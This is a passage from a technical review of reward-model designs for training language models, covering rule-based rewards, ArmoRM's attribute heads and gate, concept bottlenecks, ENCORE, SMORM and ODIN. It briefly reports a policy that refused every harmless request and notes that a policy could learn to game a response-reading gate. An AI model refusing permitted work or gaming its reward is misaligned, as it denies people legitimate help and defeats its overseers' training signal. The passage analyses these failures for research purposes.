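A plain weighted sum handles combinations of features poorly. Refusing is good only if the request is dangerous, and a judgmental refusal should lose most of the credit for refusing. To make the value of refusing depend on the request, the team uses different rules for each type of request. To reduce the credit for judgmental refusals, it adds features for whole classes of response, such as "ideal", and computes them by multiplying the relevant probabilities. If the grader assigns a 90% probability that a response refuses and a 90% probability that it isn't judgmental, the product is 0.81. If the grader instead assigns a 90%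 probability that the response is judgmental, the product falls to 0.09. The team then rescales the results across the classes.

The weights come from ranked sets of synthetic responses, in which the written policy determines the ranking. For each better response a and worse response b, the loss is

max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a))

This hinge loss is zero once the better response scores at least one point higher than the worse one. If the base model gives a judgmental refusal 0.9 and a polite one 0.4, the rules have to favour the polite one by 1.5 points to bring the loss to zero. The fitted weights therefore depend on the base model's scores, and there are so few weights that fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The researchers also used few human labels, marking 518 responses by hand to refine the grader's instructions.

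Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, also add features to a base score, but theirs are the results of checks:

r(x, y) = λ × r_base(x, y) + sum of wᵢ × aᵢ(x, y) over the selected checks

A language model acting as a router reads the prompt and decides which checks apply. One check covers instructions that a program can verify. If the prompt asks for a response under 100 words that mentions Apollo 11, the system writes a short Python script for each condition, runs both on the response, and averages the results. A response that meets only one condition gets 0.5.

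The other check covers facts. To save on searches, it looks only at claims on which two responses differ. It writes queries about those differences, gathers evidence from Google or from the model's own memory, and then scores each response. For example, if one response gives a weight of 382 kg and the other gives 21.5 kg, it checks the weight. This method misses errors that both responses share. A response's factuality score also depends on which other response it is compared with, although the formula writes it as a property of one response.

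The base score comes from ArmoRM, the attribute-head model of Wang and colleagues, and the team sets λ and every wᵢ to 1. This is simple but somewhat arbitrary, because reward models have no common scale. A full point for factuality determines which of two responses ranks higher if their base scores differ by 0.05, but it would have little effect with a base model whose scores differ by 5. Mu and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting their weights to the base model they use.

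| Design | What it passes forward | How the final score comes about | What the comparisons train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Five written texts | A reward model reads them with the prompt and response | The final reward model |
| Go and colleagues | 13 ratings and the length | Weighted sum | 14 weights |
| Ankner and colleagues | One written critique | A scalar head reads it with the prompt and response | Backbone and scalar head |
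| Mu and colleagues | Probabilities that statements are true | Weighted sum, added to a base score | The weights in the sum |
| Peng and colleagues | Results of checks | Added to a base score | Nothing new |

One advantage of adding a feature to the score rather than to the text is that a failed check always lowers the score by the same number of points. When the check result is given to a scorer as text, it can have no effect on the score.

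### Knowledge that arrives with the response

The designers argue first that separate models bring in knowledge the scorer lacks. This is clearly true of a check that searches the web. It's also true of the entity branch in the Structural Reward Model, at least as the appendix describes it, because its product knowledge graph updates every hour as new listings appear.

The case is much less clear for the fact-checking branch. In the training formula, P(a | p, r; φᵢ), the branch receives only the prompt and the response. If it corrects 382 kg to 21.55 kg, the right figure must already be stored in its eight billion parameters. A GPT-3.5 factuality rating or a self-written critique likewise relies on what the model that produces it has already learned. These features can still help, because the model that computes them may be larger than the scorer, or because writing a fact down makes it easier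 to use. But the benefit then comes from a bigger model or more computation, and a developer could instead use that computation for a bigger scalar model.

Access to a source doesn't guarantee good use of it. Peng and colleagues rely on the language model's own memory by default, and when they switched to Google, overall accuracy fell slightly. They suspect that the search results contained noise or irrelevant material. Outside knowledge is still the strongest argument for separate models, but it applies only to designs that actually look things up.

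### Easier questions

The second argument is that several easy judgements are more reliable than one hard one. Go and colleagues compare their method to divide and conquer because it breaks a question like "is this text preferable?" into a series of questions like "is this text easy to read?". Mu and colleagues say that, in their experience, language models are more accurate when they decide one specific thing, such as whether a text contains an apology, than when they rate a response against a long policy.

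As a baseline, the researchers also asked annotators to rate responses under detailed safety guidelines and trained a reward model on the ratings. The first policy trained with it refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. This happened because only a third of the harmless prompts came with an example of a bad refusal, so the training data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The safety data made up just 1% of the training set, and the researchers noticed the problem only after they had finished training the policy. When the reward includes rules, an unnecessary refusal lowers the score directly, and nobody has to make sure that the data contains enough examples of it.

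This works because "does the response refuse?" is an easy question, but many sub-questions are harder. Deciding whether a long medical answer is "fully correct", the top of the factuality scale that Go and colleagues use, can be harder than deciding which of two answers is better, since one glaring error may settle the comparison. Mu and colleagues also expect rules to be harder to apply to something like the quality of an essay, and suggest leaving such qualities to a reward model trained on human preferences.

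Splitting a judgement into features also gives people something to inspect, though how much depends on the form of the feature. Anyone can quickly look up a figure given in a fact-check, such as 21.55 kg, and a yes-or-no statement about an apology is just as easy to verify. A factuality rating of −0.569 for "Robots" is harder to dispute because it comes with no reason. Go and colleagues hope that this kind of breakdown will help people supervise models whose answers they could no longer judge as a whole. The features useful for that purpose are those whose errors a person could detect.

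## The case for named attribute heads on a shared backbone

Each side branch is a full model, so a design with five branches runs five extra models on every response. Attribute heads need far less compute because they are small output layers that all take the same vector h as input. Nineteen ratings need one forward pass, the same as a single score. But the heads can't supply a fact that h lacks, so their supporters can't claim that they add outside knowledge. Supporters argue instead that ratings carry more information than preference pairs, that the weights on the ratings can vary with the prompt, and that people can read and change the parts of the score.

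### Nineteen ratings from one vector

The best-known model of this kind is ArmoRM, short for Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model. Wang and colleagues took the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 backbone of an existing Bradley–Terry reward model, froze it, and added a linear layer with 19 outputs. For a prompt x and a response y, the predicted ratings are

r(x, y) = Wᵀh(x, y)

where W has one column of weights for each attribute. If t(x, y) is the list of ratings that annotators gave, training picks the W that minimises

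average of ‖Wᵀh(x, y) − t(x, y)‖²

Fitting W is ordinary linear regression. Because the backbone never changes, the team could run each response through it once, save the vectors and do the regression on a CPU.

The ratings come from eight public datasets. HelpSteer supplies the same five attributes as its successor, HelpSteer2. UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, supplies another five, and five more describe answers to programming tasks. The other four are a safety label and three general quality scores.

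HelpSteer uses a scale from 0 to 4 and UltraFeedback one from 1 to 10, so the team rescaled all ratings to run from 0 to 1. Both datasets include helpfulness ratings, but HelpSteer's come from 200 annotators in the United States and UltraFeedback's from GPT-4 with a different rubric, so the team kept them as two attributes. Each response has only some of the 19 ratings. A HelpSteer response has five, and the loss skips the other 14. Recent models still handle missing ratings this way. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), for example, uses a mask to limit the loss to attributes that have labels.

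Because training skips missing labels, the head for code complexity learns only from answers to programming tasks. In use, it also rates poems and medical advice, though nothing in its training makes those ratings meaningful.

Wang and colleagues prefer ratings to pairs because pairs discard information. Ratings of 1 and 5 produce the same preference label as ratings of 2 and 3. Developers often build pairs from ratings, for instance by comparing UltraFeedback's overall scores or the averages of its other four ratings. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, training on ratings also makes scores comparable across prompts, because the head has to give similar scores to any two responses that annotators marked 3 out of 4.

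This is a good reason to use existing ratings, but a weaker reason to collect new ones, since they cost more than preferences. Two annotators may also agree on which answer is better but disagree on whether it deserves a 3 or a 4, and regression fits that disagreement as if it were information. Meta's decision to drop the margin from its loss also suggests that the size of a preference may not add much.

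### Weights that depend on the prompt

Reinforcement learning needs one number, so something has to combine the 19 ratings. Fixed weights would be simplest, but a fixed blend of linear heads is just another linear head. Wang and colleagues also argue that fixed weights are too rigid, because safety matters a great deal for some prompts and hardly at all for a maths problem. ArmoRM therefore has a gate:

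g(x) = softmax(N(h(x)))

R(x, y) = g₁(x)r′₁(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x)r′₁₉(x, y)

Here h(x) is the backbone's vector at the last token of the prompt, N is a small neural network, and r′ is the ratings corrected for verbosity. Softmax turns the network's outputs into non-negative weights that sum to one. The backbone has already computed h(x) by the time it reaches the response, so the gate adds almost no computation.

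Suppose there are just two attributes, helpfulness and safety, and no verbosity correction:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Score with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Score with weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

The first set of weights, which might suit a maths problem, slightly favours A, while the second, which might suit a question about household chemicals, strongly favours B. A single fixed set of weights could not produce both rankings, because A scores higher only when the weight on safety is below 0.125.

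To train the gate, the team freezes the backbone and the heads and uses preference pairs from ten datasets. The loss is

−average of log σ(β(R_chosen − R_rejected))

where β is a single learned number that starts at 100. It's there because the scores lie in such a narrow range. Without it, the gap of 0.02 between A and B would give A a 50.5% chance of winning. With β at 100, the chance is 88%. The ranking stays the same, but the gate can now express confidence. In the published version of the paper by Wang and colleagues, training the gate takes less than ten minutes on one GPU.

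A gate that takes only the prompt as input can't account for dangers that appear only in the response. If someone asks how to clean a bathroom and the response recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, the gate may give safety a low weight because the prompt looks harmless. A developer could let the gate read the response too, but then the response would influence the weights used to score it, and a policy in training could learn to write text that lowers the weight on safety.

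The non-negative weights guarantee that a higher honesty rating never counts against a response, which makes the ratings easier to interpret. But when a child's question calls for a less complex answer, the gate can at most ignore complexity, because penalizing it would require a negative weight.

### Correcting for verbosity

Non-negative weights also caused a practical problem. Wang and colleagues found that most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so any blend of them would favour long-winded answers. They therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity rating from every other rating before the gate's weights apply:

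r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢr_verbose

They choose each λᵢ so that the corrected rating has zero correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset, UltraFeedback. If correlation means the usual Pearson kind, the right λᵢ follows in two lines:

Cov(rᵢ − λᵢr_verbose, r_verbose) = Cov(rᵢ, r_verbose) − λᵢVar(r_verbose) = 0

λᵢ = Cov(rᵢ, r_verbose) / Var(r_verbose)

This is the slope of the line that best predicts attribute i from verbosity. But the team used Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of values. That gives no simple formula for λᵢ, so they presumably searched for each one numerically.

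The correction holds only for data that resemble the reference data. Suppose that on the reference data, helpfulness ratings have a standard deviation of 0.1, verbosity ratings have one of 0.2, and the Pearson correlation between them is 0.6. Then λ = 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.3, and the corrected rating has no correlation with verbosity. Now use the same λ on new data with the same spreads but different correlations:

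| Correlation between helpfulness and verbosity | Correlation after the correction |
|---|---|
| 0.6 (reference data) | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | −0.38 |

In the second row, much of the bias towards verbosity remains. In the third, the correction goes too far and penalises verbose answers. A policy's writing keeps changing during training, so its responses will probably drift from the reference data.

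Even on the reference data, the guarantee applies to each rating separately, not to the final score. The final score can still correlate with verbosity because the gate weights the uncorrelated ratings differently for each prompt. The deduction also depends on the verbosity head's estimate rather than a word count, so a long answer with a low verbosity rating loses little. Some long answers deserve their high ratings because they are more complete, but the correction doesn't distinguish that kind of length from padding.

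### Three orders of training

ArmoRM belongs to an older family of models. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) studied networks that first predict concepts people understand and then use only those concepts to make the final prediction. One model rated ten features of a knee x-ray, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and used the ratings to grade arthritis. Another predicted 112 attributes of a bird, such as wing colour, to identify its species.

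This structure allows what Koh and colleagues call intervention. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can correct that concept and get a new grade. A reviewer could do the same with a reward model. In the earlier invented example with weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, suppose the correctness head wrongly gave the 382 kg answer 0.9, for a total score of 0.87. Changing the correctness rating to 0.1 would lower the score to 0.39.

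A bottleneck has two parts to train. Let a be the network that predicts concepts from the input x, and f the network that turns concepts into a final prediction. With c for the true concepts and y for the true answer, Koh and colleagues compare three orders of training:

- Independent training fits a and f separately. It minimises L_C(a(x), c) for the first and L_Y(f(c), y) for the second, so f learns from the true concepts, although in use it receives predicted ones.
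- Sequential training fits a in the same way, freezes it, and then minimises L_Y(f(a(x)), y), so f learns from predicted concepts.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising L_Y(f(a(x)), y) + αL_C(a(x), c), where α sets how much errors in the concepts count.

As α approaches zero, joint training becomes ordinary end-to-end training. As α grows very large, it becomes sequential training.

The training order affects which errors f can compensate for. If a correctness head rates every answer about code 0.2 too high, f can learn to compensate under sequential training, but not under independent training, where it never receives the head's errors. When a person corrects the rating, however, a compensating f still adjusts for an error that is no longer there. On the x-rays, independent training did best when Koh and colleagues replaced all ten concepts with true values, and slightly worse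 than the other methods when they replaced none.

In joint training, training on the final answer can also change what the concepts mean. When Koh and colleagues set α too low, correcting the concepts made the predictions slightly worse, because the number labelled "bone spur" had come to represent something else that was more useful to f. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes the same tradeoff, in which joint training improves accuracy at first but makes corrections less effective. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) points out that the other two training orders give the network no incentive to learn the final answer in the layers before the concept layer.

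Wang and colleagues train ArmoRM sequentially. They fit the heads, freeze them, and then train the gate on the heads' predictions. They couldn't have used independent training on their merged data, because no response has all 19 ratings. But ArmoRM differs from a pure sequential bottleneck in two ways. Its backbone learned from preferences before the heads existed, so the incentive that sequential training normally removes had already shaped h. Its gate also reads the prompt directly. Koh and colleagues call a path that bypasses the concepts a side channel, and warn that it prevents clean intervention because it may carry the same information as the concept being corrected. ArmoRM's side channel doesn't interfere with comparisons between responses to the same prompt, because it carries only the prompt, so their scores can differ only if their predicted ratings differ.

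Newer models use the same approach with different parts. For one of its reward models, *Pragma-VL* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, first trains the backbone together with heads for helpfulness and harm. It then freezes all three and trains a small network, the "metavoter", to turn the two ratings into a preference score. Unlike a weighted sum, this network could learn to let a very bad harm rating cancel out any amount of helpfulness. *IntelliAsk* (2026) trains a reward model to rate questions about research papers, keeping its 20-billion-parameter language model frozen and training only the heads. Each head is a small transformer that reads the vectors of the last 50 tokens, so it can use information missing from the final token's vector.

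### Joint training with uncertain ratings

A Bradley–Terry reward model with a concept bottleneck can also train jointly. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, describe one that they call the Concept Bottleneck Reward Model. Its score has the same form as ArmoRM's:

score(x, y) = w₁(x)c₁(x, y) + … + w₁₀(x)c₁₀(x, y)

The weights w again depend on the prompt, although the description doesn't require them to be positive or sum to one. The ten concepts include helpfulness, correctness, verbosity, safety and readability.

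The main difference is that each concept score is a probability distribution instead of a single number. For each concept, the model outputs the mean μ and variance σ² of a Gaussian, or bell curve. For two responses to the same prompt, the difference in a concept then has the distribution

c(x, y₁) − c(x, y₂) ~ Normal(μ₁ − μ₂, σ₁² + σ₂²)

Suppose the first response has a mean correctness of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the second has a mean of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The difference has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, so the first response has a 73% chance of being more correct. If both standard deviations were a tenth as large, the chance would be almost 100%. ArmoRM's scores would differ by 0.3 in either case. Laguna and colleagues use the variances to help decide which concept labels to collect.

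The formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent, which seems doubtful for two answers to the same question. An error in how the model represents the prompt will probably shift both scores in the same direction, making the difference between them more certain than the formula implies.

The model learns from two kinds of label at once:

total loss = preference loss + concept loss

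Both terms are cross-entropy losses, weighted equally by default. For the concept labels, GPT-4o judges which of two responses is better on each concept, where 0 means clearly the first and 1 means clearly the second. Laguna and colleagues therefore give up the absolute ratings that Wang and colleagues defend. A comparison on one attribute can still fail to distinguish a pair rated 1 and 5 from a pair rated 2 and 3, but it avoids the problem of annotators using a rating scale differently.

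With joint training, the correctness score could drift towards whatever predicts preferences best. It has little reason to drift in this experiment, because the team built the preference labels as a linear combination of the ten concept labels, so the concepts already contain all the information needed to predict preferences. This keeps the model interpretable, as Laguna and colleagues intended, but it removes the hardest part of the problem. Real people may prefer a response for a reason that none of the ten concepts covers, and joint training would then have to fit that reason into one of the ten scores. If the combination was also the same for every prompt, as the description suggests, the true weights never changed and the gate had nothing to learn from the prompt.

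Laguna and colleagues designed their model partly in response to ArmoRM. They object that ArmoRM has duplicate concepts, that its labels are unevenly spread across datasets, and that its backbone had already been trained on the same preference data. To avoid that last problem, they compute h with Llama 2 7B, which came out before UltraFeedback. They also fault Wang and colleagues for not testing ArmoRM's individual heads. This complaint is more serious, because a readable score is useful only if each head measures the attribute it is named for.

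### Weights from entropy instead of a gate

Some researchers accept attribute heads but not a learned gate. In *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that a gate needs extra training data, that its weights often generalise poorly to new datasets, and that its non-linear layers hide how much each attribute matters. ArmoRM supports the last point, because most of the weights Wang and colleagues trained are in the gate, which is the hardest part to interpret. The gate has three hidden layers of 1,024 units and about 6.3 million weights. The 19 heads have about 78,000 weights in total, one per head for each of the 4,096 numbers in the vector h of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

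Li and colleagues propose a method called ENCORE, which sets the weights without any training. It has heads for ten safety rules, such as respect for privacy and avoidance of toxic language. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model first rates about 70,000 pairs of responses on every rule, from 0 to 1, and the heads learn to predict these ratings by regression. ENCORE then calculates the entropy of each rule's ratings:

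H = −sum of p(z) log p(z) over all rating values z

where p(z) is the share of responses that received the rating z. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating, and highest if all ratings are equally common. The weight of rule k is

w_k = exp(−H_k/τ) / sum of exp(−H_j/τ) over all rules j

where τ is 2 by default. If there were only two rules, with entropies of 1 and 2, their weights would be 0.62 and 0.38. The method is fairly gentle. If the rater used only steps of 0.1, the highest possible entropy would be log 11, or 2.4, and no rule could have more than 3.3 times the weight of another.

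Li and colleagues distrust high-entropy rules because those rules agreed least with human preferences in their data. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one safety dataset and −0.96 on another. Ten rules is a small sample, but the pattern also held with 20 rules and a smaller rating model. Their explanation is that evenly spread ratings look like random guesses.

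A theorem in the paper supports this. In Bradley–Terry training, the gradient on a rule's weight is the sum over all pairs of an error term times the difference between the two responses' ratings on that rule. If the ratings are random guesses, positive and negative differences cancel, so the gradient stays close to zero and a weight that starts near zero stays there.

The theorem is about rules that guess at random, though, and a rule can have high entropy without guessing. A rule that gives every chosen response a 1 and every rejected response a 0 is right every time, yet it has the highest entropy that two values allow, because half its ratings are 1 and half are 0. ENCORE would still give it less weight than a useless rule that rates everything 1. Li and colleagues consider constant ratings unlikely in practice. A perfectly constant rule would not harm the ranking, since it adds the same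 amount to both responses and shrinks the other weights in proportion. A rule that is almost constant, and wrong the few times its ratings differ, would be worse. The theorem therefore adds little to the case for ENCORE, which depends on the correlation that Li and colleagues observed.

A rule's ratings may also have high entropy because the rule is irrelevant to most responses. In ENCORE's data, the rule with notably high entropy is whether the response condemns violence. Most responses have nothing to do with violence, so a rater has no clear basis for a score. ENCORE gives the rule a low weight on every prompt, including one about how to hurt someone, where the rule is most useful. A gate could raise the weight for that prompt. Weights based on entropy are easier to interpret than a gate and need no preference data, but they can't reflect that a rule matters for some prompts and not for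 others.

### Reading the score and changing it

Wang and colleagues first argue that people should be able to see why a response scored well. In their example, a reward model's output shows that a high score is 40% due to helpfulness and 60% due to length. A developer who saw this would know that the model was biased and could make the score depend entirely on helpfulness, whereas a scalar head provides no breakdown to inspect or adjust.

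Changing the weights can remove a bias only if the bias is confined to one head. Most of ArmoRM's ratings rose with verbosity, so a score based entirely on one of them would probably still favour long answers, which is why the team needed the verbosity correction. Overlapping heads cause a similar difficulty. ArmoRM has two heads for helpfulness and several for overall quality, so a developer who sets one of them to zero may find that the others compensate. And when most of the weight goes to an overall-quality head, the breakdown by attribute explains very little about the score.

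In a blog post about the model, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) give an example of the weights in use. The prompt asks for synonyms for "beautiful", and the response lists nine words. The model predicts a helpfulness rating of 2.8, close to the 3 out of 4 that human annotators gave. But the attribute with the largest weight is code complexity, at 0.20. Verbosity is next, at −0.11 from the correction, and then instruction following, at 0.08.

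Code complexity is an odd quality to weight most heavily when scoring a list of synonyms. But the gate is trained to predict preferences, so its weights don't have to make sense to a person, and the code-complexity head may happen to respond to something useful in ordinary text. A developer who dislikes the result can set that weight to zero for prompts that don't involve code and rescale the rest, without retraining anything. The ranking might get worse, since the weight presumably helped predict preferences. But the developer can see the odd weight and test the model without it, which a single linear head on the same backbone wouldn't allow.

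## Middle positions: auxiliary training heads and sparse internal features

ArmoRM's backbone was frozen, so attribute ratings never changed it. In an auxiliary-loss design, the backbone trains alongside the heads, so the ratings can change the vector h that the scalar head uses. A sparse autoencoder also gets features from a single network, but it splits an internal vector into thousands of features without using ratings.

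### Two heads trained together

Zhang and colleagues call their model SMORM, short for Joint Single and Multi-Objective Reward Model. Its scalar head has weights w_S and its attribute head has weights W_M, and both are linear layers on the shared backbone. Training minimises the sum of the Bradley–Terry loss and the squared error on the annotators' ratings, t:

−average of log σ(w_S·h_chosen − w_S·h_rejected) + average of ‖W_Mᵀh − t‖²

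The pairs and the ratings can come from different datasets. In an early experiment, the team kept only HelpSteer2 responses that also appeared in its preference pairs, so the attribute head added labels but no new text. Later experiments combined pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data, with ratings from HelpSteer2 or UltraFeedback.

The two losses affect each other only through the backbone, so if the backbone were frozen, each head would train exactly as it would alone. If the longer answer is also the more accurate one in every preference pair, the Bradley–Terry loss can't separate length from accuracy. Ratings that mark some long answers as incorrect can train the backbone to represent accuracy separately, but the scalar head may not use that information.

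Zhang and colleagues give the two losses equal weight by default, but the effect of equal weights depends on the rating scale. On a scale from 0 to 4, an error of one point on one attribute adds 1 to the squared error, which is more than the Bradley–Terry loss of 0.69 when the model scores both responses equally. If a developer rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1, the same error adds only 0.06.

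The trained model can produce a score in three ways:

- SMORM-F uses the scalar head alone.
- SMORM-L uses the mean of the attribute ratings.
- SMORM-M averages the scalar score and the mean rating.

The mean of HelpSteer2's attribute ratings includes complexity and verbosity. A response rated 3 for helpfulness, 3 for correctness, 4 for coherence, 1 for complexity and 1 for verbosity has a mean of 2.4. If padding lowered its helpfulness to 2 but raised its complexity to 2 and its verbosity to 3, the mean would rise to 2.8. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues describe long responses as incurring a style penalty, but a plain average rewards them. For one comparison, they replaced the average with a gate like ArmoRM's.

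SMORM-M also averages two quantities with no common scale. If training spreads the scalar scores widely, the ratings will hardly affect the result.

The team first considered combining two separate reward models, one for preferences and one for attributes. That needs two forward passes per response, and the weak attribute model lowered the combination's performance. Researchers still train on both kinds of label. *Diffusion Reward Models* describes a single model that learns from ratings and preference pairs by removing noise from scores, which lets it predict a distribution of scores for each response.

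### What Theorem 1 guarantees

In the team's experiments, policies trained with SMORM-F did about as well as those trained with SMORM-M, even though SMORM-F ignores the attribute head. Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain this. If r_s is the scalar score and r_m is the mean predicted rating, then for every prompt x and response y,

r_m(x, y) ≥ c·r_s(x, y) − ε

where c and ε are constants that don't depend on the response. A response with a high scalar score therefore can't have a mean rating below a certain floor. The theorem assumes that h has a bounded length, that the feature vectors vary in every direction, and that both heads have reached the best possible weights for unlimited data. It also assumes a positive correlation between the preferences and the ratings, which the paper writes as

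α = μ_SᵀΣ_M⁻¹C_M, with α₁ + … + α_K ≥ 0

Here μ_S is the average of h_chosen − h_rejected, and K is the number of attributes. Σ_M⁻¹C_M looks forbidding, but it is the formula for the best attribute weights in a linear regression. Multiplying it by μ_S gives the average gap between chosen and rejected responses on each predicted attribute. The condition therefore means that, on average, chosen responses have a total predicted rating at least as high as rejected ones. A developer could check this by running the attribute head on the preference pairs. The constant c simplifies in the same way, at least in the version of the problem that the proof uses:

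c = average gap in r_m / average gap in r_s

Zhang and colleagues consider the condition reasonable because annotators usually choose the response that is better on most attributes. It probably does hold for most preference datasets, but it's a condition on the total, so the wrong attributes can satisfy it. With invented gaps:

| Attribute | Gap when annotators favour accuracy | Gap when annotators favour length |
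|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Correctness | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Coherence | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Complexity | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Verbosity | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The mean rating differs by 0.2 in both columns. If the average scalar gap is 0.8, c is 0.25 in both, so the theorem gives the same guarantee. In the second column, a high scalar score guarantees a good mean rating mostly because long answers raise the mean. The theorem also allows a total of zero. Then c is zero, and the inequality no longer links the two scores.

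The theorem gives a lower bound on the mean attribute rating, and a response with a higher bound can still have a lower rating. Zhang and colleagues correctly note that if response A has a higher scalar score than response B, its lower bound is higher too (as long as c is positive). They suggest that the scalar head can therefore guide the attribute head's preferences, but the higher bound alone doesn't establish this. Their proof bounds the leftover term in both directions, so the mean rating r_m lies between c·r_s − ε and c·r_s + ε, where r_s is the scalar score. For example, suppose c = 0.25 and ε = 0.2, with ratings centred so that zero is average. If A has a scalar score of 1.2 and B has one of 0.4, A's mean rating can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, and B's anywhere from −0.1 to 0.3. A could then have a mean of 0.15 and B one of 0.25. The bounds guarantee the order only if the scalar scores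 differ by more than 2ε/c, which is 1.6 here.

ε could also be very large. It equals the maximum length of h divided by the square root of λ_min, multiplied by the size of the part of the attribute weights that doesn't follow the scalar head. Here λ_min is the smallest average squared difference between chosen and rejected feature vectors along any direction. If h has a length of up to 10 and λ_min is 0.0001, the first factor is 1,000. Zhang and colleagues remark that h has more dimensions than the data needs, which suggests that some directions hardly vary and λ_min is small. If scores span only a few points, they will always be above a floor hundreds of points down, so the floor guarantees nothing useful.

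The proof also replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with a squared loss and assumes that both losses give the scalar head the same direction, which is true for some distributions of features but not in general. It never uses the fact that the backbone was trained jointly. The same inequality would hold for attribute heads fitted to the frozen backbone of an ordinary reward model, if its features met the conditions, so the theorem can't show that joint training helps.

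A second theorem addresses that question by treating every label as a noisy measurement of the same underlying parameters. Adding ratings to preferences then makes the estimates more precise and lowers the expected squared error of both heads. This assumes that the same backbone parameters are right for both tasks. If people supply the preferences and GPT-4 supplies the ratings, the best backbone parameters may differ between the tasks, and sharing a backbone then introduces an error that the theorem assumes is negligible. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether joint training helps.

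### A length head that developers discard

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses an auxiliary head to capture length, which shouldn't affect the scalar score, unlike the qualities that SMORM's ratings describe. The developer discards the length head before training the policy.

Both heads are linear layers on a shared backbone. For each response, one outputs a quality score q and the other a length score l. The preference loss uses their sum:

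preference loss = −log σ((q_chosen + l_chosen) − (q_rejected + l_rejected))

On its own, this loss has no effect on how the two heads divide the work, because the sum of two linear heads is just another linear head. A second loss supplies the division:

length loss = |ρ(q, number of tokens)| − ρ(l, number of tokens)

where ρ is the Pearson correlation across a training batch. This loss is lowest, at −1, when the length head tracks the token count perfectly and the quality head doesn't track it at all. A third loss, |w_Q·w_L|, pushes the weight vectors of the two heads towards a right angle. That alone wouldn't be enough, since two perpendicular directions can still give correlated scores if the features themselves are correlated. A quality head with all its weights at zero would minimise the extra losses without learning anything, so the team fixes the overall size of each weight vector.

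Consider a pair in which the annotator chose the longer response:

| Response | Quality score | Length score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen, longer | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Rejected, shorter | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

During training, the model gives the annotator's verdict a probability of 69%, as the scalar model in the first worked example did. During reinforcement learning, only the quality score counts, and it favors the shorter response by 0.1. This is possible because the length score accounts for the annotator's preference.

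ArmoRM's verbosity correction has the same purpose, but Wang and colleagues apply it after training and rely on a predicted verbosity rating. ODIN uses the actual token count, which needs no annotation, and its backbone can adapt during training. Both methods can undervalue answers that are long because they are more complete.

Measuring the correlation across a batch can also miss a length preference, because a batch mixes prompts that need answers of different lengths. Suppose a short question has answers of 100 and 200 tokens, an essay prompt has answers of 900 and 1,000, and the quality head scores the shorter answer in each pair 1 and the longer one 2. The correlation between length and score across the four responses is only 0.12, even though the longer answer scores higher in both pairs. A quality head could therefore keep a preference for answers that are long for their prompt.

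The method needs a measure of every quality the developer wants to remove. Chen and colleagues say every head but one must have its own supervision, since a network has no general way to separate qualities without it. A program can count tokens or bullet points, but removing a preference for flattery this way would require a reliable measure of flattery.

### Splitting a vector into sparse features

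A sparse autoencoder finds features without a list of things to look for. It's a small network that takes an internal vector h, with d numbers, and re-expresses it as M features, where M is much larger than d. The most common kind has two parts. The encoder computes how strongly each feature is present, and the decoder uses those strengths to rebuild the vector:

z = TopK(W_enc(h − b))

ĥ = W_dec z + b

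TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero, and b is a learned offset. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared reconstruction error. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes another common version, which sets only negative values to zero and penalises the total strength of the features, so that most of them fall to zero during training.

To see what sparsity does, suppose h has two numbers and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder uses the same directions and no offset, h = (3, 4) gives strengths of 3, 4 and 5. If K is 1, only the third feature is kept, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) gives back (3, 4) exactly. One active feature therefore describes a vector with two nonzero numbers. Real autoencoders have to describe millions of texts with a few active features each, which favours features that correspond to recurring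 patterns. Researchers hope that people can recognise many of those patterns, but the training doesn't require them to be recognisable.

### A reward score built from sparse features

The model in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* is called SARM, for Sparse Autoencoder-enhanced Reward Model. Its score is a weighted sum of the features at the last token of the response:

score(x, y) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_Mz_M

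The team builds it in two stages:

1. Train the autoencoder. The researchers run about 50 million passages of ordinary web text through a Llama 3 model and take vectors from its middle layer. They use only the vector at the last token of each sentence, because a reward model needs features of whole statements more than features of single words. This stage uses no preference labels.
2. Train the reward model. The researchers discard every layer above the middle one, attach the encoder there and freeze it. They then train the remaining layers and the weights w₁ to w_M with the Bradley–Terry loss on the 80,000 Skywork pairs.

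For the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, h has 4,096 numbers and the autoencoder has 16 times as many features, 65,536. At most 192 features, about 0.3%, are active at once. Removing half of the layers shrinks the model to 4.3 billion parameters, including roughly 0.3 billion for the encoder.

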